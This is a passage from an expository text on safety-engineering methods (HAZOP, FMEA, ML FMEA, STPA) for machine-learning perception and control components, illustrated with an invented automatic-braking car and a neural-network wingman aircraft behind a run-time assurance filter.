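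They call a deviation at either of the two lower levels a latent hazard, because it cannot cause an accident without passing through the system level. In the usual vocabulary, such deviations are causes of hazards. Deliberate attacks go into the same tables, listed as threats. In the data-collection example, the deviation is an attack, the threat is data poisoning, and the cause is someone contaminating the images. The proposed safeguard is a detector that uses data provenance, the record of where each image came from. For labelling, the deviation "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy, and the safeguard is to check the labels. The braking car would yield a similar row, in which "less" applied to the collection of dusk images gives a detector that detects people poorly at dusk.

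Qi and colleagues propose two ways to link the levels. In the first, the team looks for a causal connection between deviations that share a guide word, such as "no action" in the vehicle and "no localisation" of the dock. This method is weak because causes and effects often have different guide words. Wrong labels, for example, could produce a network that finds no dock. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and that the technique works only in the ideal case where the words match.

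The second way is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that assigns probabilities to the connections. It could show how much a provenance check reduces the chance that poisoned data has an effect. But the probabilities in the paper's diagram are only illustrative, and the paper leaves open how to obtain real ones.

The analysis of the network's interior adds the least. One row lists too few layers as the cause of imprecise image-feature extraction and more layers as the remedy. This general advice about neural networks doesn't help a team decide whether this vehicle will miss its dock. Qi and colleagues themselves assume that remedies are easier at the higher levels, and would let a team stop there once it has found and mitigated all the hazards.

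### Testing a list against images

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) compared the rows of their analysis with the behaviour of working software, which none of the analyses discussed so far does. They chose HAZOP over failure mode and effects analysis because it suits systems that are poorly understood at first, and because its guide words stimulate ideas.

Zendel and colleagues applied guide words to the path of light. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, reflects off objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm then processes the image. They divided this path into seven parts with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium or the texture of an object. Applying 17 guide words to each parameter gave 884 combinations. At least three contributors covered each part, and they compared their results. After a year they had 947 meaningful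 entries, more than the number of combinations because some combinations had several meanings. For instance, "no" applied to an object's texture means a uniform surface, on which an algorithm cannot match points between two images.

Most of the entries, which are called visual hazards, are better understood as possible triggering conditions, because glare or a blank wall is not a hazard in itself. The entries are meant to help people choose test images. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger write in a short article about the project that developers could select the right 100 kilometres of driving for a test instead of driving a million.

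Zendel and colleagues tried the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and searched three public datasets for them. They found only 34 in the 2006 Middlebury set of indoor scenes, 57 in its 2014 successor and 76 (about a quarter) in KITTI, a set of road scenes. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and interacting light sources.

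The experts then marked the affected areas in the images, and Zendel and colleagues ran six algorithms on the images. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave results similar to whole images, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI are less reliable because more than half of its pixels had no reference distance.

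This is good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties. It is weaker evidence for the guide words, because nobody asked a second group of experts to mark difficult areas without the list. All six algorithms were hand-coded, but *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise with more datasets and included a trained neural network. Images with listed conditions were again over-represented among the difficult ones, including for the network.

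### What a row cannot tell

A guide-word table gives a team a traceable list of conceivable deviations before any model exists. A reviewer can follow the 0.8-second limit back to the hazard, and data collectors can see that they need recordings of pedestrians stepping out at dusk. But the table doesn't show whether a given detector reports late, or how often. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that SHARD's findings are only as reliable as the match between the analysed design and the built system. For a trained component, nobody can fully check that match by reading the design.

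Qi and colleagues note that HAZOP also assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design, which makes it easy to overlook accurate outputs that lead to harm. In the case of the removed lane marking, a team that analyses "distance to the lane marking" finds no deviation, because the car measures the distance correctly. If the team analyses "boundary of the lane now in force" instead, the guide words "other than" prompt it to consider that the car may be using the old line. The choice of parameters therefore matters as much as the choice of guide words, but HAZOP gives less guidance on it.

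### Long lists and different teams

Critics can object that such lists could be extended indefinitely. For lane centring alone, six parameters, ten guide words and three kinds of road give 180 combinations, and Molloy and McDermid want to add a column for operating modes, such as pulling away from a standstill. They acknowledge the risk of a "combinatorial explosion" and respond by modelling functions at a suitable level and skipping guide words that only repeat earlier results. Their 26 deviations on three kinds of road give 78 combinations. The checklist for images has also kept growing, to more than 1,000 entries in Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023).

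Molloy and McDermid point out that these problems still reach vehicles on the road, in reply to a related complaint that competent designers would find them anyway. They also cite a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not reject physically impossible values, a check that looks obvious once written down.

The method's dependence on the team is harder to address. According to Stefanakos and colleagues, SHARD is only as good as its analysts' creative thinking. Zendel and colleagues reported in 2017 that different people interpreted the same general entry in considerably different ways. They therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision, agreeing on one precise description for each entry and merging duplicates, which left 117 entries. At least two people examined each dataset, and the team set aside entries on which the experts disagreed. They found 48 of the 117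 entries in at least one dataset. Another 50 appeared in none, including dried mud on one lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves.

Merging entries and applying stricter rules about what counted as an example probably made the team's judgements more consistent, but these changes also show how much a coverage figure depends on the list. In 2015, KITTI contained 76 of 289 relevant entries, or 26%. In 2017, it contained 14 of 117, or 12%, although the second check also included a newer KITTI set. A developer who reports that a test set covers 70% of the known conditions has to identify the list and explain how the team counted.

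Molloy and McDermid propose to handle the amount of work by sharing it. Makers of civil aircraft keep lists of hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design is new. Molloy and McDermid give the example of the Airbus A380, which has steerable landing gear instead of the freely swivelling wheels on many large airliners, and so has the added hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Car makers could share tables for lane centring or cruise control in the same way. However, an engineer can see steerable wheels in the drawings and knows which rows to add, while a retrained detector may have new weaknesses even though its drawings, interfaces and stated purpose are unchanged.

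## Failure analysis of datasets and training steps

A detector's drawings do not show what it has learned, so some engineers analyse how it is made, from collecting and labelling images to training the network and installing it in the car. One method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which teams can apply to the steps of a process as well as to the parts of a product. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the US military developed the method in 1949, and Ford later adapted it for the car industry.

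*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides an FMEA into four stages. The team identifies the possible failure modes, confirms the causes and effects of each, ranks them by risk and acts on the worst. For a car's camera, one failure mode might be a fogged lens, which a worn seal could cause. The immediate effect is a blurred image, which may make the car brake late.

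Machine learning teams can apply FMEA to a model's outputs or to the process of building the model. Analyzing the outputs can show that mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is dangerous, but not why the detector makes that mistake. Analyzing the building process can suggest why, but the team needs other information to judge how much harm the mistake does.

### Which wrong answers matter

*A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) adapts FMEA to models that classify objects. Its classification FMEA takes failure modes from a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against the classes the model predicts. Each cell where the two differ is a possible failure.

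The method also accounts for uncertain classifications. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, group "pedestrian" and "cyclist" under a broader foreground class, and foreground and background under a class for any object. A model that cannot tell a pedestrian from a cyclist can then output "foreground". Czarnecki considers such broad classes easier to analyse than a separate probability for every class.

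The effect of a wrong answer depends on the driving policy, the rules by which the car responds to each class. Suppose a car slows to walking pace near pedestrians, passes cyclists at 8 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 metres, and ignores the background. The pairs of objects and answers below are Czarnecki's, while the effects follow from these invented rules:

| True object | Model's answer | What the car does | Effect |
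|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian or cyclist | Applies the more cautious rule | None |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passes at 8 metres per second | Less time to stop if he steps out |
| Pedestrian | Background | Does not slow down | May hit him |
| Mannequin | Pedestrian | Slows down for no reason | Delay, and a risk from traffic behind |

A low-confidence output does no harm here because the car responds to it with caution, but a wrong output with high confidence does not trigger that caution.

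In their case study of automated driving, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki set out the classes, the perception module and the driving policy. They assessed how much each departure from the policy would reduce safety and progress along the route, and then assessed the individual cases in the confusion matrix. Teams that use this method should treat false alarms as a risk to safety as well as to progress.

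As with a guide-word table, a team can do most of this work before training, but it needs the trained model to count the errors in each cell. A single cell can also contain both harmless and deadly errors. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that missing an object can be hazardous when it is near and harmless when it is far away.

Dividing the cells by distance, speed and so on would soon become laborious. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) instead uses a function that estimates how much risk a given perception error adds in a given state of the system. The study built this function into the training loss and collected more data where the risk was most sensitive to errors. In a camera-based system that helps aircraft avoid each other, this reduced collision risk by up to 37% compared with a baseline. The result supports weighting errors by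 their consequences, although the weights came from a calculation rather than an expert team's FMEA.

### Training as a production line

Car makers use process FMEA to identify how a production line could make faulty parts. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) treat machine learning development as a production line, with the model as its product. The process has eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from its use. They describe 37 potential failures across these steps and suggest mitigations from ordinary machine learning practice. Invented scenarios involving the car with automatic emergency braking can illustrate four of these failures.

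During data collection, the failure is an incomplete set of images. The car's makers might record in a northern city in June, when dusk comes so late that few people are out walking. The training set then contains few people at dusk, and the detector does not learn to recognise them well. Schmitt and colleagues recommend deliberately sampling rare situations, with constraints on season, time of day and weather where these matter.

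Data validation takes place before training on the images. Suppose a camera has shifted in its mount, so its images no longer line up with the distances from a laser scanner. If software uses the scanner to place boxes around pedestrians, the boxes will land beside them, and the network will learn from the wrong part of the picture. The mitigation is to compare depth measurements from different sensors and mark the recordings in which they disagree.

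During training, the network may overfit, meaning it fits its training images so closely that it does badly on new ones. Schmitt and colleagues suggest cross-validation, in which the development team divides the data into parts, trains several times with a different part left out, and checks whether the results agree. This would reveal a network that has memorised particular images, but not the gap left by recording in June, because every part would have the same gap and the results could still agree.

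After deployment, an update might make the detector react to reflections from street lamps. If the makers cannot undo the update, cars will keep braking for no reason until a new version is ready. A rollback function mitigates this by restoring an earlier release whose limitations the makers know and can guard against. Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting a deployed model keep learning, since it could acquire behaviour nobody has validated.

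Several of the other mitigations do not fit their failures. For example, the remedy for incorrect scaling of the input data is to automate the creation of new features, and the remedy for inadequate features is to document how the team transformed the data. Documentation helps people find a mistake later but does not prevent it. The order of the steps is also odd for a safety method, because deployment comes before validation. Schmitt and colleagues do want a model to meet performance thresholds before deployment, but a team that followed the numbering could put an unvalidated detector on the road.

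A more serious weakness is that none of the eleven steps covers labelling or identifies which hazards of the whole system the model could contribute to.

### The 2026 revision and the evidence for it

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) filled both gaps by adding two steps. In "Step Zero", a team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Step 5 covers how the team constructs the ground truth (the answers a model learns to reproduce) or, for a component that learns by trial and error, the reward signal. For the braking car, the team would use Step Zero to record that the car may fail to keep a safe distance from a person in its path. It could use Step 5 to record that labellers might overlook people in dark coats.

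The revision illustrates these steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It introduces new criteria for rating severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning. It also matches the method's documents to five standards and technical reports, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Five of the six people who wrote the first version worked for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth worked for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They know both development and certification, but they also have an interest in a method that developers can use and certifiers will accept. They say that a completed template can support the claim that a team developed its pipeline "with the highest level of rigor". The template can show that the team considered certain failures, but not that the mitigations worked.

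In 2025 Schmitt and colleagues left a proof of concept to future work. The 2026 paper calls the method proven and refers to validation across industries, but the method's own developers report that validation. In Torc's *Advancing safe machine learning*, Schmitt says his favourite benefit of the method is that it gives machine learning engineers and safety experts a shared language. This is plausible, and a trial could test it. At *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Torc invited feedback from an audience that the host put at more than 500. The turnout suggests interest in the method, but no independent team appears to have published a comparison of projects with and without it.

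*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) provides some outside evidence for the general approach. It applied FMEA to a simplified clinical process that includes a machine learning system, and found that such a system fits smoothly into the analysis. However, it warns against reusing its ratings, because the process is generic, and notes that a full FMEA of a complex workflow can take a lot of time.

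### Multiplying three ratings

The 2025 template ranks failures by a risk priority number. A team rates each failure's severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. A high detection rating means the team would probably not catch the failure in time.

Suppose labellers sometimes draw no box around people in dark clothes at dusk. The team gives severity a 9, because the detector may learn to miss such people on the road. It gives occurrence a 4. It gives detection a 7 because the same labellers prepared the test data: if they overlooked the same sort of people there, the test will count the detector's misses as correct. The risk priority number is

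9 × 4 × 7 = 252.

If a second group labels the test images independently and the detection rating falls to 3, the risk priority number drops to 108. Severity stays at 9 because an undetected error is as dangerous as before.

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings can put failures in the wrong order. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while one that makes the car brake jerkily might score 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. A team working down the list would deal with the jerky braking first, although the other failure has the highest possible severity. The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and the product of the ratings has no clear meaning.

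Small disagreements about the ratings also have a large effect on the risk priority number. If another team rated the labelling error one point lower on each scale, the result would be 8 × 3 × 6 = 144. One point higher on each would give 10 × 5 × 8 = 400. *Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* (2023) likewise criticises the number's subjective ratings and doubtful accuracy. It proposes using machine learning to predict the risk of component failures from past records. It calls this "ML-FMEA" too, although it uses machine learning to carry out an FMEA rather than applying FMEA to machine learning.

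Car makers already have an alternative to the risk priority number. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* explains that a handbook American and German industry bodies published in 2019 assigns each failure a high, medium or low action priority. Schmitt and colleagues cite a later edition of the handbook, but their 2025 template keeps the risk priority number. Action priority avoids the multiplication but still depends on the same three ratings. With either ranking, a team can guard against the worst mistakes by separately reviewing every failure of the highest severity.

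Occurrence is especially hard to rate for data. The medical study rates it by frequency, from below 0.01%, where failure is unlikely, to above 5%, where failures are inevitable. If a dataset shows 100,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them in dark clothes at dusk, and labellers overlook 400 of those 1,000 but nobody else, the error rate is 0.4% for the whole dataset and 40% for the people most at risk. The first figure falls in the middle of the scale, and the second is far above the 5% threshold. Both are correct, but the second is the better guide to the hazard. The team can calculate it only if they already suspect that dark clothes at dusk are a problem.

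### Hazard analysis of the data themselves

A team could avoid some of these problems by analysing a planned data set before collecting any data. Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023) recommend this for aircraft in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, which was funded by a US Army aviation and missile centre. Their analysis starts from the data requirements, the plan for obtaining the data, and the hazards that safety engineers have identified for the whole system. Analysts work out how a failure in each feature or source of the data would affect the model and then the system, much as they would for components in an ordinary FMEA.

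Data collectors can use the results to see what matters most. Once the data are collected, the team compares them with the analysis to find gaps. It can fill a gap with synthetic data or compensate for it with a requirement on another part of the system. Carter and colleagues want any remaining gap documented for the certification authority. ISO/PAS 8800 has its own dataset requirements for road vehicles.

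For the braking car, an invented analysis might include these rows:

| Defect in the data | Effect on the model or its test | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition: no people at dusk in rain | The detector never learns to recognise them | The car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path |
| Wrong labels: boxes around reflections in shop windows | The detector reports people who are not there | The car brakes hard with traffic close behind |
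| Imbalance: one dusk image for every thousand by day | Training favours accuracy by day over accuracy at dusk | The car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path |
| Leakage: nearly identical images in training and test data | The test overstates the detector's accuracy | The makers permit a speed at which the car cannot stop in time |

Two defects can lead to the same hazard but need different remedies. If the dataset has no images of people in the rain at dusk, the team has to record some. If such images exist but are rare, the team may be able to give them more weight in training. Czarnecki says coverage should also include near misses, which for a pedestrian detector could be mannequins and statues. He lists determining how much data is enough as a challenge, and a hazard analysis does not resolve it either.

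For wrong labels, Czarnecki suggests measuring how often labellers disagree, and notes that a label may need as many as six independent votes. Disagreement can reveal confusion about whether someone pushing a bicycle is a cyclist. Measuring it helps less with the man in the dark coat, because six people looking at the same dark image may all overlook him. A thermal camera recording the same scene could reveal him.

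Leakage can happen even when no image appears twice. Suppose a camera records ten images per second, and the team assigns 80% of the images at random to training and the rest to testing. Each test image has neighbours a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that neither is in the training set is about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so about 96% of test images have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. The team can prevent this by assigning each recording entirely to one set, preferably with different places and days in each set.

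Leakage also exposes a limit of FMEA, which typically identifies the effects of single failures, according to an aerospace guideline that Carter and colleagues quote. Leakage weakens the test that the team relies on to detect other failures. If the team rated overfitting as easy to detect because it had a separate test set, that rating is wrong once the test set is no longer independent. An analysis that examines one row at a time can miss this, so whoever finds leakage should reopen every row that relies on the test.

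Carter and colleagues propose a procedure but do not report a trial of it. Their example of a data FMEA is an extract from CV-HAZOP, the guide-word list for computer vision, which had 1,469 entries by then. They leave estimating the expected effect on a trained model, and its probability, as further steps.

### Khlaaf's objection

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf argues that FMEA suits AI only as part of a wider analysis. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, two years before the ML FMEA appeared, and posted it on a preprint server in June 2026.

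Khlaaf starts with hardware, where engineers know what an electronic part should do and can measure how often such parts fail at random, for instance because of radiation. Software fails systematically. If two threads access a shared variable wrongly, the flaw stays until someone changes the design, and a random failure rate does not help find it. Trained models are harder still, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Khlaaf also objects that analysing the failure of parts overlooks behaviour that emerges from the whole system. She recommends building on a system-level framework such as MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, and using FMEA only for individual components.

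The point about random failures applies less to a process FMEA, because some pipeline failures occur at rates that people can count, such as when data packets go missing or tired labellers skip boxes. Other failures are single decisions, such as never asking for images taken at dusk. It makes little sense to rate how often that happens, so the row's risk priority number means very little, though the row is still a useful reminder to ask for the images. The 400 people in dark clothes lie somewhere in between, because the team can count the missing boxes, but they all have the same cause.

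Khlaaf's point about the whole system was a serious problem for the 2025 version. She notes that rigorous development practices are meant to reduce risk, not to identify it, and the template consists largely of such practices. It has a column for effects on the higher-level system, but Schmitt and colleagues leave it for each team to fill in. A team could follow most of the recommended practices without considering how the car might hurt someone.

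Step Zero requires the team to ask this question, but the answer depends on the hazard analysis done in that step, and FMEA is a poor choice for that analysis. The 2018 study of an unmanned protective vehicle found that a design FMEA can give hints about how the system fails but does not cover effects on the vehicle's surroundings. According to the study, it is also difficult to find a complete, or even representative, set of scenes for investigating those effects.

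The analysis now covers some of the accurate outputs that lead to harm. For the uncrewed aircraft that banked left, a team could find the gap in the reward at Step 5 if Step Zero had listed a collision with an aircraft that follows the rules. For the car that followed a removed lane marking, the row would cover conditions missing from the data.

The hazard of a driver trusting the braking too much is harder to assign to a step in the pipeline, because no step has failed. A team can record it at Step Zero, but only if its analysis there covers what drivers do as well as what the car does.

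## Analysis of the control loop around a model

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can account for a driver who trusts automatic braking too much. It treats safety as a control problem. A program, a driver or a manager is supposed to keep the car away from people, and an accident happens when that controller gives a wrong command, gives no command, or gives the right command without effect. Analysts therefore diagram who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives, before they look for what could go wrong.

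In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to explain why analysing the control loop helps. The lander had to shut off its engines when sensors on its legs detected touchdown, but unfolding the legs also triggered false signals. This behaviour was known, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) draws the accident as a control loop in which a false signal causes the computer to record that the craft is on the ground and send a command that would have been correct there. A false output from a learned detector can cause a braking program to send the wrong command in the same way.

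### The braking car in four steps

The details of the car below are invented, but the steps are those of the handbook. In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, here injury to people and damage to vehicles, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Two will do for this example:

- H1: The car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path.
- H2: The car brakes hard although its path is clear.

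A lorry close behind would make H2 dangerous, but it belongs to the surroundings, so analysts leave it out of the hazard.

In the second step they draw the control structure. Written as a table, it looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Brake, accelerate, switch automatic braking on or off | View of the road; a lamp on the dashboard |
| Braking program | Brake, with a chosen force | Positions of pedestrians from the detector; radar echoes; wheel speed |

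The detector sits on the feedback path and is not a controller, because it issues no commands. Its output shapes the braking program's process model, which is the stored picture of the world that a controller uses to make decisions. The control algorithm is the set of rules that turns this picture into commands. The driver's beliefs serve as a process model, and the driver's habits serve as a control algorithm.

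Analysts can check the drawing by asking what information each controller needs. To brake in time on a wet road, the braking program needs information that the road is wet, but nothing in the table provides this information. Analysts can find this kind of gap before they consider any failures.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types. In the table, the car is travelling at 14 metres per second when a man steps out 21 metres ahead. As in the guide-word example, the car needs 14 metres to stop and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car can travel 7 metres, which takes half a second, before it has to start slowing down, so the brakes must receive the command within 0.3 seconds.

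| Type | Unsafe control action of the braking program | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not command braking when a person is in the car's path | H1 |
| Provided | Commands hard braking when the path is clear | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Commands braking more than 0.3 seconds after the man steps out | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards him | H1 |

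The context has to describe the actual state of the road. "When the program has wrongly recorded a clear path" would be a mistake because it gives a cause, and the analysis identifies causes in a later step. Rewriting a row as its opposite produces a safety requirement, such as commanding the brakes within 0.3 seconds in this situation. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete but, as with Smith and colleagues' four modes, this does not guarantee that an analyst will think of a particular context, such as a man in a dark coat on the road.

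In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from each row to loss scenarios that explain how it could happen. The controller may have failed, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. Analysts also look for cases where the command is right but does not work, for example because the road is icy. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing bare causes such as "sensor failure", because such a list leaves out how causes combine and turns the analysis back into an FMEA.

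This step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Three scenarios in which nothing breaks

Suppose the detector finds the man in the first image. Processing an image takes 0.2 seconds. The tracker passes on a pedestrian only after three detections, which adds another 0.2 seconds at ten images per second, and then the brakes take 0.2 seconds. Every part meets its specification, but together they take 0.6 seconds and the car has only 0.5. The car covers 8.4 metres before it starts to slow, has 12.6 metres left, and hits the man at about 4.4 metres per second.

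This detector would get a perfect score in a test on single images, and a list with one row per part would miss the problem because no row covers the total delay. A HAZOP team could find it with the guide word "late" if the team examined the whole path from image to brakes. If the designers let the tracker report after two detections, the car stops just in time, but more false alarms get through, which makes H2 more likely.

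In the second scenario, the man is carrying a sheet of plywood. The detector labels him a road sign, with a score of 0.97, and the braking program does not brake for road signs. The radar detects an obstacle in the same place. But radar also responds to manhole covers, so the designers made the program discard any echo that a high-confidence camera detection accounts for. The program therefore records a clear path and does not brake.

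An FMEA of the detector would probably list the wrong label, and an FMEA of the radar would show no fault, because the radar's reading was correct. The danger comes from the rule that combines their outputs. The rule treats 0.97 as a measured probability of being correct, when it is only a number that the network produces. The controller therefore receives correct feedback and ignores it, which Leveson and Thomas count among the ways a process model goes wrong. The designers could fix the rule without retraining the detector, for instance by having the car slow down whenever the camera and radar disagree for more than a few images.

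In the third scenario, low sun blinds the camera and the braking program suspends itself. The dashboard lamp stays green because it only indicates that the computer is running. The driver takes it to mean that the car is monitoring the road, and looks down at the radio. In STPA, the driver is a controller with a wrong process model. Analysts ask what feedback the driver received and how the driver interpreted it, as they would for a software controller. The same analysis covers a driver who trusts the system too much after months of faultless braking, because that experience is also feedback.

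In 2026, Stefanakos and colleagues used guide words to analyse the technical faults of their mammography robot, and used STPA only to find unsafe actions by the people around it. A radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable. A patient might move before the robot has returned to its rest position. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, including misreading a status indicator and relying too much on the automation.

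One resulting requirement is that the robot must show when an automated decision, such as a detected posture, is still provisional. Another is that the X-ray must stay locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. The analysis relies on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion, so it is still unknown how often radiographers would make these errors with the real robot.

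### A flight controller behind a filter

In the braking car, the trained model supplies feedback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studies a loop in which a trained model gives the commands. It analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The team did the analysis before the system was developed, to find its requirements.

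The network's commands first pass through a filter, which Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance. It enforces a minimum distance from the lead and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeds limits such as its permitted speed, and the pilot can also take over at any time. At each moment the filter chooses the command *u* that solves

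minimise ‖*u*_des − *u*‖² subject to *BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every *i*,

where *u*_des is the network's command and *x* is the state of the aircraft. The filter thus changes the command as little as the safety constraints *BC*ᵢ allow, and passes on a safe command unchanged.

The constraints have to look ahead. A wingman may be at a legal distance from the lead but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Each constraint therefore uses a margin *h*ᵢ(*x*), defined so that the aircraft can stay safe as long as the margin is not negative:

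*BC*ᵢ = (rate of change of *h*ᵢ) + α(*h*ᵢ) ≥ 0.

The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. The margin may shrink quickly when the system is far from danger, but it must not shrink once it reaches zero.

The control diagram includes the ground station, both aircraft, the pilots, the filter and the monitor, with 17 signals inside the wingman alone, but it shows the network as a single box. The network's output to the filter has only four unsafe control actions: a dangerous command, no command, a badly timed command, and a failure to send data to the recorder. The table gives "training that does not consider safety constraints" as the cause of a dangerous command, and the remedy is to penalise violations during training or to train with the filter switched on. This is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any learned controller.

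The entries for the network's surroundings are much more specific. The filter might send a speed in feet per second to a part designed for knots, or take too long to compute an answer. A crew member might switch it off and on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead. The monitor might show the pilot the wrong status, so the pilot does not realise somebody needs to fly the aircraft.

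Even when the filter works perfectly, the wingman can keep the required distance and still fly into the lead's jet wash, the disturbed air behind its engines. Staying there can cause a loss of control. The filter has no information about jet wash, so Hobbs and colleagues make the safety pilot responsible for this hazard.

The analysis also changed the design by showing the need for further signals, including one that reports the network's status to the crew, and for a check that the wingman is far enough from the lead and from the edge of the permitted area before anyone activates the network. These are useful results for a system that existed only on paper. But Hobbs and colleagues describe their tables as work in progress, and without a flight test for comparison, nobody can tell how many hazards are missing from them.

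### Extending the diagram into the model

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues tried to analyse the inside of the learned component. Some of them had helped extend HAZOP to the layers of an underwater vehicle's neural network a year earlier. Their initial survey found 144 papers, of which they kept 31 that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Only two of the 31 modelled how people developed the system as well as how it operated, and none divided a component into smaller parts.

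DeepSTPA extends the control diagram to cover development, from preparing the data through training and evaluation to deployment. Developers are treated as controllers, and choosing a reward or a training setting is a control action. The method also extends the diagram into the network, treating its layers as separate functions that pass signals to each other.

They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error. Its network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Qi and colleagues started from an existing STPA of emergency braking and reported five unsafe control actions:

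| Unsafe control action | Where it arises | Found by standard STPA, according to Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete design of the reward | Preparation for training | No |
| Wrong training settings | Training | No |
| The component does not give the correct braking signal | Operation | Yes |
| A layer extracts too little information from its input | Inside the network | No |
| The estimated reward differs from the true one | Inside the network | No |

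The first row is the most valuable because it would lead a team to the gap in the reward of the uncrewed aircraft that banked left. But Qi and colleagues go too far when they write that the original method cannot identify such actions. The *STPA Handbook* includes an example control structure that covers both development and operation. The survey shows that analysts rarely draw the development part, which is more a fault in how they apply the method than in the method itself.

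A team does not need new categories to analyse model retraining. In the standard form, a row for the braking car might read: "The training team releases a retrained detector when nobody has measured its misses at dusk." The row contains a controller, an action and a context, and the action leads to H1. Working backwards from this row, an analyst might find that the team's only feedback is an average error rate, and require a separate error rate for each light level.

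The two rows about the network's interior are weaker. "The estimated reward differs from the true one" is not a command, has no context, and is true of any such network to some degree. The suggested remedies include balancing exploration (trying new actions) against exploitation (repeating good ones) and storing past experience for reuse in training, but the training stage that Qi and colleagues describe for this system already involves both. A team would learn little from these rows beyond what is in a reinforcement learning textbook.

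In a final comparison, Qi and colleagues rate standard STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively". They rate the time and difficulty involved as low for standard STPA and high for DeepSTPA. These ratings are their own judgments and are not based on a count of hazards. DeepSTPA keeps the whole standard diagram and adds to it, so it was very unlikely to find fewer hazards. The comparison does not show whether the extra findings were worth the extra work.

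### Where the diagram should stop

Drawing layers is an attempt to analyse models that lack separate modules. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that a conventional control system has separate modules for perception, planning and movement, which analysts can examine one by one. A network trained end to end turns sensor readings directly into commands, and its control logic is spread over the whole network, so there are no inner controllers to draw. Examining every combination of state and action also soon becomes impossible. They therefore divide a modelled drone's mission into phases and search for loss scenarios by experiment.

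Defenders of the standard method can answer that hazards are not inside the network. The *STPA Handbook* treats hazards as system states that are unsafe whatever their cause, and an unsafe control action describes the actual situation, so neither depends on what happens inside a controller.

To test this answer, suppose the braking car's makers replace the detector, the tracker and the braking program with one network that turns camera and radar data directly into brake force. H1, H2 and the four unsafe control actions stay the same, except that "the network" replaces "the braking program". The 0.3-second limit still applies, and engineers can measure the network's delay against it. The driver can still misread the green lamp. Analysts can still require protection outside the network, such as a lower speed at dusk or a separate radar that can apply the brakes.

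The case of the man with the plywood is hard to analyse because the new network has no list of pedestrians, no score of 0.97 and no written rule for discarding radar echoes. Writing that the network "does not register the man" is as uninformative as the entry "incorrect interpretation of camera data" in Molloy and McDermid's tables, because it gives an analyst no reason to choose new training images over a different reward or a larger network.

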